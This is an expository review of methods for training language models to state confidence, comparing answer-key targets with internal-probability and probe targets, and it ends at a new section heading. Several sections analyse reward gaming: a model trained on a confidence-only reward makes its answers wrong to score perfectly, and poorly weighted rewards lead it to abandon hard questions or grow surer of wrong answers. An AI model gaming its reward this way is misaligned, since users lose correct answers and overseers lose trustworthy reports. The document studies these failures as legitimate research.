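# Training Language Models to State Confidence: Answer Accuracy or Internal Probabilities as the Target

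## Two things a confidence report can be trained to match

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It nearly always answers a factual question, even when its training gave it no basis for an answer. A common remedy is to ask the model to also give a number, say from 0 to 100, for how likely its answer is to be right. This number is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Without special training, the numbers tend to be too high, and since at least 2022 researchers have tried to train models to state better ones.

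Training a model to state its confidence requires a label, the number that the model should have written. In an example from *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-14B was asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990. It answered York and stated 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. Xi and colleagues ran a small classifier over the model's internal activations, got a score of 0.665, and replaced the 85 with 66. One could argue that the label should instead be 0, because the answer was wrong, or one could have the model answer the question twenty times and use the share of correct answers.

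A confidence report can be trained to match a correctness target or an internal target. A correctness target is a training label or reward that depends on whether the model's answers are right. An internal target comes from the model's own probabilities, its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, or its hidden states (the lists of numbers its layers pass along as it processes text). Most published training methods use correctness targets, as Xi and colleagues observe in their literature review, and few use internal ones.

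Stated confidence is a convenient case for the wider question of what to check a model's reports about itself against. There is no agreed reference for a model's account of why it gave an answer, but a stated confidence can be compared with two things. One is whether the answer was correct, which requires an answer key. The other is the model's own behaviour, which can be measured from its probabilities or by asking it the same question many times. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes the contrast as one between output that matches the external world and output that matches the model's internal state.

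### Labels from an answer key

The simplest correctness target is a single bit. A grader compares one answer with the reference and records 1 for right or 0 for wrong, so York gets 0. The bit is a noisy measure of how well the model can answer the question, because a lucky guess gets the same 1 as an answer the model reliably recalls.

Empirical accuracy removes much of that noise. It is the share of a model's sampled answers to one question that are correct. For one of their comparison runs, Xi and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and used this share as the label. Multiple-choice questions make the sampling unnecessary, because one can read the model's probability for each option directly. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, define a model's accuracy on a question as

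$$\text{Acc} = p(\text{correct option} \mid \text{question, options}).$$

This formula is a correctness target because computing it requires knowing which option is correct, even though it contains one of the model's own probabilities.

The choice between the single bit, which describes an answer, and empirical accuracy, which describes a question, depends partly on when the model states its confidence. Yax and colleagues ask for the estimate before the model answers, so there is no answer to grade and only a question-level label makes sense. Xi and colleagues have the model reason, answer and then state its confidence, so either label could work.

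### Labels from the model itself

Answer probability is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. When the answer is one letter, this is a single number. In *Direct Confidence Alignment*, Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025) replace the model's stated confidence with the probability of the chosen letter, then train the model to prefer the edited response to the original. They deliberately treat the internal probability as ground truth, without reference to accuracy.

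When an answer has more than one token, the token probabilities have to be combined, and papers do this differently. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses their ordinary mean. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the ordinary mean is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.60, while the probability of the whole sequence is 0.36.

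The text before the answer affects the measured probability far more than the choice of mean does. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and measured its probability in several contexts, across five models and four datasets. The probability averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also requested a confidence. A model's probability for its answer is therefore well defined only for a specified prompt, and a label built from it depends on which prompt is used.

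Answer consistency takes a different route and measures how concentrated a model's answers to one question are. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, draw 20 further answers to the question and define the model's confidence in an assertion $A$ as

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } A}{20}.$$

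They count contradictions instead of requiring that answers have the same meaning because models vary in how much detail they give. "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" are not equivalent but do not conflict, and a measure based on equivalence would count the difference as uncertainty.

For multiple choice, Yax and colleagues compute consistency without sampling, from the entropy $H$ (a measure of spread) of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options:

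$$\text{Con} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

The result ranges from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option takes all the probability, but it is not itself a probability. If a model gives 0.7 to one of four options and 0.1 to each of the others, repeated sampling would pick the most likely option about 70% of the time, yet the entropy formula gives 0.32. This difference is harmless in a study of correlations, which is how Yax and colleagues use the measure, but the number would need rescaling before a model could state it to a user as its confidence.

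Models can be trained to express the consistency of their answers in words as well as numbers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) sample answers from a model, add hedges such as "possibly" or "likely" that match how consistent the samples are, and fine-tune the model on the hedged answers. The procedure requires only the model and a set of prompts.

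### Why a probe is a mixed case

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden state. The one that scored York at 0.665 has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token before the answer, $w$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Its input comes entirely from inside the model. Its weights do not. Xi and colleagues learned them from about 10,000 of the model's answers to questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, each of which another language model had graded right or wrong.

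Such a probe can score a new question without an answer key, so its label is internal in that respect. But the probe was fitted to grades of past answers, and the same hidden state would have received a different score if those grades had been different. A good result from training on probe scores is therefore not evidence for internal signals alone, because the correctness grades also shaped the scores.

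A well-fitted probe can still give a wrong answer a fairly high score. If about two thirds of the graded answers whose hidden states resembled the one behind "York" were right, the probe should score "York" near 0.665, even though "York" is wrong.

Some probes are internal throughout because neither their inputs nor their training targets depend on reference answers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, sampled ten answers per question and trained probes to predict whether the answers would differ in meaning more than they did for the median question. As a baseline, they trained a classifier that used only the words of the question. At the layer where the probe first became informative, the probe failed to beat this baseline in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task. This is a reason for caution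 about the word "internal", since a probe may detect which questions look hard without reading anything the model has computed about them.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers at that confidence: of all the answers to which a model attaches 70%, 70% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

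$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{average confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\,\bigr|.$$

If a model states 0.9 on half its answers and gets 70% of those right, and states 0.5 on the rest and gets 50% of those right, its ECE is 0.1. The value depends somewhat on the choice of bins. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, moving from 15 bins to 10 lowered one probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034.

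A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence is uninformative. Yona and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged but make calibrated scores too low. When a dataset contains several answers to each question, a score can get a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it is poor at picking the right answer to any one question. Xi and colleagues therefore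 also compute a version of AUROC that compares only sampled answers to the same question.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, with lower values better. York at 85 costs $0.85^2$, or about 0.72, and York at 66 costs about 0.44. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one. It also splits into parts:

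$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is calibration error, resolution is how far the confidence score separates groups of answers with different accuracy, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

Ghosh and colleagues show that stated confidence can have a low ECE and still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. On 842 questions, they compared a model's stated confidence, given as one of five verbal labels, with agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). Its ECE was low because its values stayed near the average. Only 28% of the answers were right, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task the recalibrated confidence never rose above 0.50.

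All of these scores require the confidence and the correctness label to refer to the same answer, as Kim and Kang state explicitly. For instance, a reader can't use a probability for the reference answer to judge whether the model's own answer is right.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and a specified internal signal of the same model, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, define it for a response $R$ that makes $n$ assertions $A_1, \dots, A_n$:

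$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\,\text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i)\,\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{conf}$ is the consistency measure given earlier, and $\text{dec}$, for decisiveness, is the probability a reader would assign to the assertion from its wording alone, as estimated by a second language model. For a short answer with a stated confidence, the formula reduces to one minus the gap between that confidence and $\text{conf}$. If 13 of 20 resampled answers were compatible with York, the model's $\text{conf}$ for York would be 0.65. Stating 85% would then give a faithfulness of 0.80, and stating 65% would give a perfect 1, even though York is the wrong answer.

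The formula can use different internal signals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, apply the same idea to answer probability, measuring its average absolute difference from stated confidence. A faithfulness figure therefore means little unless the signal is reported with it. Confidence expressed in words, unlike a stated number, also has to be interpreted, and a model may use "I think" differently from its readers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid relying on human interpretations by averaging the model's own consistency over all the sentences in which it uses a given phrase.

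Average faithfulness over many responses is a flawed way to compare models, because a model that never hedges can score well just by being confident. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence in that answer. If its average confidence is 0.9, it scores 0.9. To remove this advantage, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by internal confidence, average faithfulness within each bin, and weight the bins equally. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a cMFG of about 0.5 however confident it is, because the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence runs evenly from 0 in the top bins to 1 in the bottom ones.

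They treat 0.5 as the baseline for a strategy that ignores internal confidence. That is right for a model that is always fully decisive, but a model that attached 50% to every answer would have an average gap of only 0.25 and a cMFG of 0.75, which is higher than the best score in their own tests of prompted models (0.70). A cMFG above 0.5 therefore does not by itself show that expressed confidence follows the internal signal. One also has to check whether the two rise and fall together, as Yona and colleagues did by plotting one against the other.

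### Where the two targets part

Four invented multiple-choice questions show when the choice of target matters. Option A is correct in all four, and the model answers with its most probable option, breaking ties at random. Answer consistency here means the entropy-based version.

| Question | Option probabilities | Right-or-wrong label | Empirical accuracy | Answer probability | Answer consistency | Correctness probe |
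|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | A 0.97, others 0.01 each | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | High |
| Half-known | A 0.50, B 0.50 | 1 or 0, equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Middling |
| Guessed | 0.25 each | 1 a quarter of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Low |
| Confident error | B 0.97, others 0.01 each | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 | Depends on the hidden state |

Empirical accuracy and answer probability agree exactly on the first three rows and differ by 0.96 on the last. For any multiple-choice question, answer probability minus empirical accuracy equals the probability of the option given minus the probability of the correct option. This difference is zero when the answer is right and largest for confident errors, which are wrong answers that the model gives consistently and with high probability. The most probable option is always at least as probable as the correct one, so when the model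 gives that option, answer probability is never lower than empirical accuracy and can err only toward overconfidence.

This changes a little when answers are sampled at random, because the model will then answer C once in a hundred draws to the question it knows. Empirical accuracy labels that answer 0.97, because it describes the question as a whole, while answer probability labels it 0.01. The internal label is much closer to the truth here, since C is wrong.

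On the confident error, the scores reverse along with the labels. A model that states a confidence of 0.97 has perfect faithfulness to its answer probability but a Brier score of 0.94, close to the worst possible. If it states 0.01 instead, its Brier score improves to almost 0 but its faithfulness drops to 0.04, so no single number does well on both measures.

Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness with a thought experiment about this row, in which a model has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy channels and repeats it consistently. To be calibrated, the model would have to hedge heavily, which would misrepresent its internal state. They also raise a practical objection. If a model cannot distinguish its true answers from its false ones, requiring calibration leads it to hedge everything equally, so its hedges carry no information. In the 2026 paper, they call the remaining confident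 errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

The case against matching internal probabilities is that users mostly want to know whether the answer is right. Reporting 97% confidence in a false answer harms them more than a vague report would, even if the 97% accurately describes the model. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this when they write that their method will be most useful where internal confidence is already better calibrated than stated confidence. Much of the disagreement depends on whether anything inside a model distinguishes a confident error from a known answer. If something does, training on correctness could teach the model to report it, and the probe's entry in the last row would be low. Otherwise, training on correctness can lower the stated confidence for confident errors only by also lowering it for known answers that look the same internally.

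How much the choice of target matters for a set of questions depends on how many confident errors the model makes on them. Yax and colleagues point out that a competent model reaches high accuracy by consistently choosing the correct option, so the better the model, the more closely consistency predicts accuracy. Where confident errors are rare, the two targets give nearly the same labels, so good calibration after training doesn't show which signal the model has learned to report.

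## What each training objective rewards in theory

One can work out much of a training objective's effect on paper by computing the average score for each combination of answer and stated confidence. Training pushes the model toward the combination with the highest average, though a real run may stop short of it. This calculation shows that some sensible-looking rewards encourage wrong answers.

### Correctness minus squared confidence error

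In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual score for models that reason before answering is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence then earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the squared error of the stated confidence from this score. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

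$$R = c - (p - c)^2.$$

A right answer earns $2p - p^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2 = a^2 - (p-a)^2.$$

The last form shows that the best report for any given answer is $p = a$, the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $a^2$, which rises with $a$, so the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. For example, an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.36, while one with a 0.3 chance has at most 0.09.

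The correctness term creates the incentive to answer well. Without it, an honest report has an expected score of $-a(1-a)$, which is highest when $a$ is 0 or 1. A model could then get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the confidence term alone, it learned to do this, and its accuracy fell to zero.

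### Which scoring rules keep the incentive to answer well

The squared error is one of many proper scoring rules, and most of the others need more care. Let $S(p,c)$ be the penalty from any proper rule and $\lambda$ the reward for being right. A model that reports honestly can expect

$$W(a) = \lambda a - a\,S(a,1) - (1-a)\,S(a,0).$$

Better answers always pay if $W$ never falls as $a$ rises. Its slope is

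$$W'(a) = \lambda - \bigl[S(a,1) - S(a,0)\bigr],$$

since the terms that come from adjusting the report cancel when the report is already optimal. The bracket is the extra penalty for turning out right rather than wrong at the same stated confidence. It is largest at low confidence, where a right answer makes the report look bad. The reward for being right has to cover it.

For the squared error, the bracket equals $(1-a)^2 - a^2 = 1 - 2a$, which never exceeds 1, so $\lambda = 1$ is enough. The logarithmic score gives a penalty of $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one, so its bracket is $\ln\frac{1-a}{a}$. This grows without limit as $a$ approaches 0, so no finite $\lambda$ is large enough. Damani and colleagues conclude that the construction works for bounded proper scoring rules.

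However, boundedness only guarantees that some value of $\lambda$ works, and it is easy to choose one that is too small. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers the reward $c - k(p-c)^2$ and shows that it is safe only for $k \le 1$. At $k = 2$, an honest report earns $a(2a-1)$ on average, which is negative whenever $a$ is below one half. A model with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.08 for an honest attempt but get 0 for writing nonsense and stating no confidence. With the logarithmic score and a reward of 1 for correctness, the break-even probability is higher, at about 0.65.

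They also characterise every smooth reward that pays $f(p)$ for a right answer and $g(p)$ for a wrong one. There has to be a single function $h$, never positive, such that

$$h(p) = \frac{f'(p)}{p-1} = \frac{g'(p)}{p},$$

and $f$ has to be at least as large as $g$ at the lowest confidence. Under the first condition, the slope of the expected reward is $h(p)(p-a)$, so raising the report pays when it is below $a$ and costs when it is above. It also means that $f - g$ never shrinks as confidence rises, so checking the lowest confidence is enough. The plain 1-or-0 reward meets both conditions with $h = 0$ everywhere. It rewards good answers, but no report earns more than any other. The result also suggests a repair for the logarithmic score. If its weight is about 0.19 and the model cannot state a confidence below 1/203, the conditions hold.

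Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on a 3-billion-parameter model using HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Training on correctness alone gave accuracies of 62.7%, 42.5% and 21.0% on easy, medium and hard questions. Adding the squared error at $k = 1$ made almost no difference (63.2%, 41.8% and 20.3%). At $k = 2$, accuracy dropped to 53.0%, 23.2% and 9.6%. The relative drop was smallest on the easy questions and largest on the hard ones, as expected if the model stops attempting questions it is likely to get wrong.

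The conditions describe incentives and don't determine the outcome of a particular training run. On the unmodified HotpotQA questions, setting $k = 2$ lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Damani and colleagues found something similar with the logarithmic score. Their model gave up on nearly every question in an artificial task that involved guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, but it lost only a few points on HotpotQA. Conversely, one of Tan and colleagues' rewards satisfies all the conditions, yet training with it gave 33% accuracy on the easy questions in a mathematics dataset, compared with 53% when only correctness was rewarded.

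Rewards with the same optimum can also penalize errors differently. The squared error penalty is the same in both directions. If the true chance is 0.5, stating either 0.9 or 0.1 lowers the expected reward by 0.16. Another of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives $p$ for a right answer and $p + \ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. It has the same optimum, but stating 0.9 lowers the expected reward by about 0.40 and stating 0.1 by only about 0.11. This difference matters when a model can't always find the true chance, because it affects whether the model tends to overstate or understate its confidence. Models trained with rewards that penalize overstatement more heavily tended to be less overconfident.

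### From a number to a token

The derivations so far treat stated confidence as a number that training can adjust smoothly. A language model writes a token, and before writing it holds a probability for every possible confidence value. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, define a loss directly on those probabilities. If the model gives probability $q_i$ to the token for confidence $i/N$, where $N$ is 100 for percentages, the loss is

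$$\ell(q, c) = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(c - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

They call it the tokenized Brier score. For an answer with chance $a$ of being right, its expected value is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(a - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2 + a(1-a).$$

The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from $a$, so it is smallest when all the weight is on the available value nearest $a$, as the paper's theorem states. If the true chance is 0.667, the model should put all its probability on "67".

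The theorem matters because fine-tuning a model to write "100" after right answers and "0" after wrong ones, with the ordinary loss for predicting text, has a different optimum. That loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text. At a true chance of 0.667, the model would write "100" two thirds of the time and "0" otherwise. If it always wrote its most probable token, it would state 100% for every answer with a better than even chance of being right. The tokenized score also uses one right-or-wrong label per question, but its optimum is the intermediate value.

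Li and colleagues don't need a separate reward for correctness. Their loss applies to the confidence token after the answer is already written, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing a worse answer.

### The optimum depends on the information used

All these results recommend reporting the true chance of being right, but that chance is not a fixed property of an answer. As Damani and colleagues note in a footnote, once a model has written an answer, the answer is simply right or wrong, and any probability between 0 and 1 reflects limited information or limited computation. The optimum is therefore always relative to what the report is based on. If $Z$ stands for that information, then

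$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p-c)^2 \mid Z\bigr] = \bigl(p - \mathbb{E}[c \mid Z]\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}(c \mid Z),$$

and the best report is $\mathbb{E}[c \mid Z]$, the rate of right answers among all cases with the same $Z$.

In this formula, $Z$ can be something other than the model's own state, such as the question's topic, its length, or whether it mentions an obscure name. A model that has learned its accuracy on each topic, and states that figure for every question on the topic, is perfectly calibrated on the training questions and does as well as possible using topic alone.

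The squared error rewards finer information, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions right, and its hidden state shows that half of its answers are certain to be right and the other half have a 0.8 chance of being right. Stating 0.9 throughout gives an expected Brier score of 0.09, while stating 1 and 0.8 where each applies gives 0.08. Using its hidden state would improve the model's score by only 0.01, and training may not find so small an improvement, especially if the question's topic is easier to learn from. Yona and colleagues similarly warn in their 2026 paper that a model might learn a rule such as hedging whenever a question names a rare entity, and so imitate self-knowledge without having any.

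Training on correctness can produce better confidence estimates than a model's own statements without using that model's internal state. Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers without access to GPT-4o's probabilities or hidden states. Across five datasets, its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for the confidence GPT-4o stated itself. GPT-4o had no comparable training, so the experiment doesn't show whether using its internal state would have helped.

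### When a probe label and a correctness label have the same optimum

A correctness probe takes a hidden state $H$ and returns an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. An ideal probe would return exactly $L = \mathbb{E}[c \mid H]$. Suppose one uses $L$ as the label and trains a student (the model that learns to state the confidence) with squared error. If the student bases its report on information $Z$, its best report is $\mathbb{E}[L \mid Z]$. When everything in $Z$ is also contained in $H$, the law of total expectation gives

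$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid Z] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[c \mid H] \mid Z\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[c \mid Z].$$

This is also the optimum for right-or-wrong labels. The average of the probe's scores over all cases that look alike to the student equals the rate of right answers in those cases.

The agreement goes beyond the optimum. For any report $p$ that depends only on $Z$,

$$\mathbb{E}(p-c)^2 = \mathbb{E}(p-L)^2 + \mathbb{E}(L-c)^2.$$

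The last term does not involve the report, so both labels rank all possible reports in the same order. An ideal probe label therefore gives the student no more reason to use its internal state than a correctness label does. If a student trained on probe labels states its confidence more accurately than one trained on correctness labels, the cause must be finite data, an imperfect probe, the training method, or information that the student has and the probe lacks.

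When data is limited, a probe provides a less noisy training target than grades do. If an answer has a 0.665 chance of being correct, a single grade is still either 0 or 1, and it takes about 90 grades of similar cases for their average to typically fall within 0.05 of the true chance. An ideal probe would output 0.665 every time. A real probe has to be trained on grades, but it has few parameters and combines evidence from thousands of answers, which removes most of the noise before its outputs are used as labels for the student.

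A student trained on internal probabilities also learns the probe's errors. If a probe returns 0.665 for a group of answers of which only half are right, the student learns 0.665, and more questions of the same kind won't correct it. When the target is answer accuracy, errors in individual grades average out as data accumulate, at least if the grader is sound.

The training method can easily outweigh both effects. The equivalence assumes squared error. If one instead edits the confidence in a training text and fine-tunes the model to predict that text, the model learns a mixture of "0" and "100" from right-or-wrong labels, but intermediate numbers from probe scores. Probe scores would then do better even if they held no extra information. Empirical accuracy is a fairer comparison here because it also takes intermediate values.

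The condition that $H$ contains $Z$ can also fail. The probe of Xi and colleagues reads the hidden state just before the answer, whereas the student states its confidence after writing the answer. Suppose the model could write either York or Glasgow from the same hidden state, and Glasgow is correct. The probe gives both answers the same score, so training on its scores doesn't reward the student for distinguishing them. Training on grades would reward higher confidence in Glasgow, provided the student can compute something after writing the answer that separates the two.

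### A new topic

A faithful report and an accurate one can be close on the training questions but differ widely on others. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.8 to every answer it gives. Half of its training questions are on physics, where it gets 90% right, and half are on history, where it gets 70% right. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its answer probability has an ECE of zero on the whole training set.

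Training with answer probability as the target teaches the model to report 0.8 in both topics. Training on correctness, with topic as the available information, teaches it to report 0.9 in physics and 0.7 in history. Averaged over both topics, the correctness target does slightly better, with an expected Brier score of 0.15 compared with 0.16 for the probability target.

Now the model is given questions about law, which it answers correctly half the time while still assigning its answers a probability of 0.8. The model trained on internal probabilities continues to state 0.8. The model trained on accuracy states 0.9 if it treats law like physics and 0.7 if it treats law like history, and the training questions do not determine which. At an accuracy of 0.5, the expected Brier score of a report $p$ is $0.25 + (p-0.5)^2$.

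| Report on law questions | Gap from answer probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (answer probability) | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 (treated like physics) | 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 (treated like history) | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (the actual accuracy) | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The two reports trained on correctness are equally unfaithful, but one is more accurate than the faithful report and the other is less accurate. The most accurate possible report is the least faithful in the table. Neither training target produces this report, because neither the training questions nor the constant answer probability indicates that law questions are harder.

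The example deliberately puts the internal signal at a disadvantage by keeping it constant. If the model's answer probability had dropped to 0.55 on law, a faithful report would have dropped too, giving an expected Brier score of about 0.25 without any graded law questions. A model that had learned only the accuracy of each graded topic would still have no basis for its confidence on law. How well faithful reporting works on new questions therefore depends on whether the internal signal falls where accuracy falls.

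### A target that training can move

Training doesn't change the answer key, but it can change the internal signal, because the same weights produce both the model's answers and its stated confidence. If the objective rewards agreement between stated confidence and the internal signal, training can achieve it by changing either one.

Suppose a model answers York, which is wrong, in 60% of samples and Glasgow in 40%, and always states a confidence of 0.95. The training objective rewards each response with minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and the current share of samples that give the same answer. The York responses receive $-(0.95-0.6)^2$, or about −0.12, and the Glasgow responses receive about −0.30, so reinforcement learning makes York more likely. As York's share grows toward 95%, the gap for York responses closes and their reward approaches its maximum. The model's stated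 confidence then matches its consistency, but only because the model has become surer of a wrong answer while the stated confidence stayed at 0.95.

The reward without a correctness term had the same problem, because a model could make its answers wrong to match a confidence of 0. Adding a reward for right answers fixes that, since the model then earns less when its answer doesn't match the answer key. The added reward helps less with the agreement reward. When a model's candidate answers to a question are equally likely to be right, it can become more consistent without becoming less accurate, and the agreement reward gives it a higher score for doing so.

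Computing the labels once from a saved copy of the model and then freezing them prevents the signal from drifting toward the report. But frozen labels describe the old model, while the right level of uncertainty depends on what the model currently knows. Yona and colleagues call this problem with static training data the bootstrapping paradox. Training a model to write "I don't know" about a fact it has since learned teaches it to express doubt that it doesn't have. Recomputing the labels keeps them current but lets the signal drift again. A compromise is to freeze the labels for a short stretch of training, then remeasure the signal and check that neither the model's accuracy nor the spread of its answers has shifted.

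Even training that ignores confidence can make a model's internal probabilities less informative. A model's expected correctness on a question is the average chance that its possible answers are right, weighted by how often it gives each one. This average is highest when the model always gives its best answer. Its consistency is then 1 on every question, even those where its best answer is a guess. Damani and colleagues saw something similar in a model trained only on correctness. On HotpotQA, the average probability of its answer tokens greatly overstated its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.36. They suggest that the model had committed to an answer during its reasoning, before writing it out. Yona and colleagues also cite evidence that post-training tends to damage well-calibrated signals. One could take the labels from the earlier model, but the stated confidence would then describe that model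 rather than the one in use.

### Who needs which kind of report

A user who decides whether to act on an answer needs the number to be accurate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by deriving a reward from such decisions. Each user has a threshold $t$ and acts on the answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$. Acting on a right answer is worth 1, acting on a wrong one is worth −1, and not acting is worth $2t-1$. With these values, acting is the better choice exactly when the chance of being right is above $t$. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over all users is

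$$\int_0^p (2c-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2pc - p^2.$$

This is the same reward that Damani and colleagues built by adding a correctness term to the squared error. The derivation gives the squared error a practical meaning. If the true chance is $a$ and the model states a higher number $p$, the users it misleads are those with thresholds between the two. Averaged over all users, misled or not, the loss is

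$$\int_a^p 2(t-a)\,dt = (p-a)^2.$$

In the law example, stating 0.8 when the true chance is 0.5 causes users an average loss of 0.09. Only people whose thresholds for acting are between 0.5 and 0.8 bear this loss, so someone who acts only at 0.9 or above loses nothing.

Other distributions of thresholds lead to other proper rules. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward meeting their conditions is a weighted average of this kind, apart from added constants. Choosing among those rewards therefore means deciding which users matter most. Faithfulness does not appear in the derivation, because users benefit from knowing what the model computed only to the extent that it helps predict whether the answer is right.

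An engineer checking the model may want to know whether it would give the same answer if asked again, whether later training has changed its internal probabilities, or whether an error comes from missing knowledge or careless reporting. Training a model to report its answer accuracy can hide overconfidence in those internal probabilities. On the law questions, a report of 0.5 would be ideal for users but would mislead the engineer, who would expect the model's answers to vary more than they do, because the model gives them a probability of 0.8.

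Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the better aim for ordinary users too, because current signals separate right answers from wrong ones poorly. In published studies of factual questions, AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and found that cutting errors to 5% by refusing to answer would mean withholding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%. They propose instead that the model answer and say how sure it is. Users then keep the correct answers and can treat a wrong answer given with suitable doubt as a hypothesis to check. They consider this feasible because the model only has to detect its internal confidence, say 0.6, and put it into words, which requires information already inside the system rather than access to the truth.

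This is a good argument against refusing to answer, but it isn't a reason to prefer faithful reports to accurate ones. A model that states a well-calibrated chance of being right also keeps its correct answers and warns the user about the doubtful ones. Yona and colleagues object that a model can be calibrated by hedging everything equally, but this doesn't apply to the squared error, which rewards a more informative report whenever the model has the information to make one.

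Their account of the benefit to users also depends on accuracy, because a faithful report is useful only to the extent that the model's internal confidence predicts whether its answers are correct. They note that 60% of the answers given with 60% internal confidence will be correct "if the confidence is well-calibrated". Without that condition, the user learns from the hedge how the model would behave if asked again, but little about whether to believe it. They compare the model to a doctor whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a guess. Patients value that distinction because firm diagnoses usually turn out to be right, and they would soon stop listening to a doctor who was sincerely certain and often wrong.

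Yona and colleagues could answer that no one has an answer key for users' future questions, so a report fitted to old grades may fail on them, as the physics-like report does on law. They accept that a confident error remains a hallucination even when the model reports its confidence faithfully. Such errors give an engineer a reason to want the faithful report, because comparing it with an answer key shows which wrong answers the model was confident in and which it doubted. A report adjusted toward accuracy would make the two harder to tell apart.

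## Internal and stated confidence in models not trained for calibration

Training a model toward an internal target assumes that it already has some confidence in its answer, which its report could match. If answer probability, answer consistency and probes all measured the same quantity, it would matter little which one supplied the training labels, and poor reports could be explained by the model's failure to express that quantity. Researchers have examined these questions in models without calibration training by correlating the signals with each other and by altering the models' activations to see whether the stated confidence changes.

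### Correlations across questions

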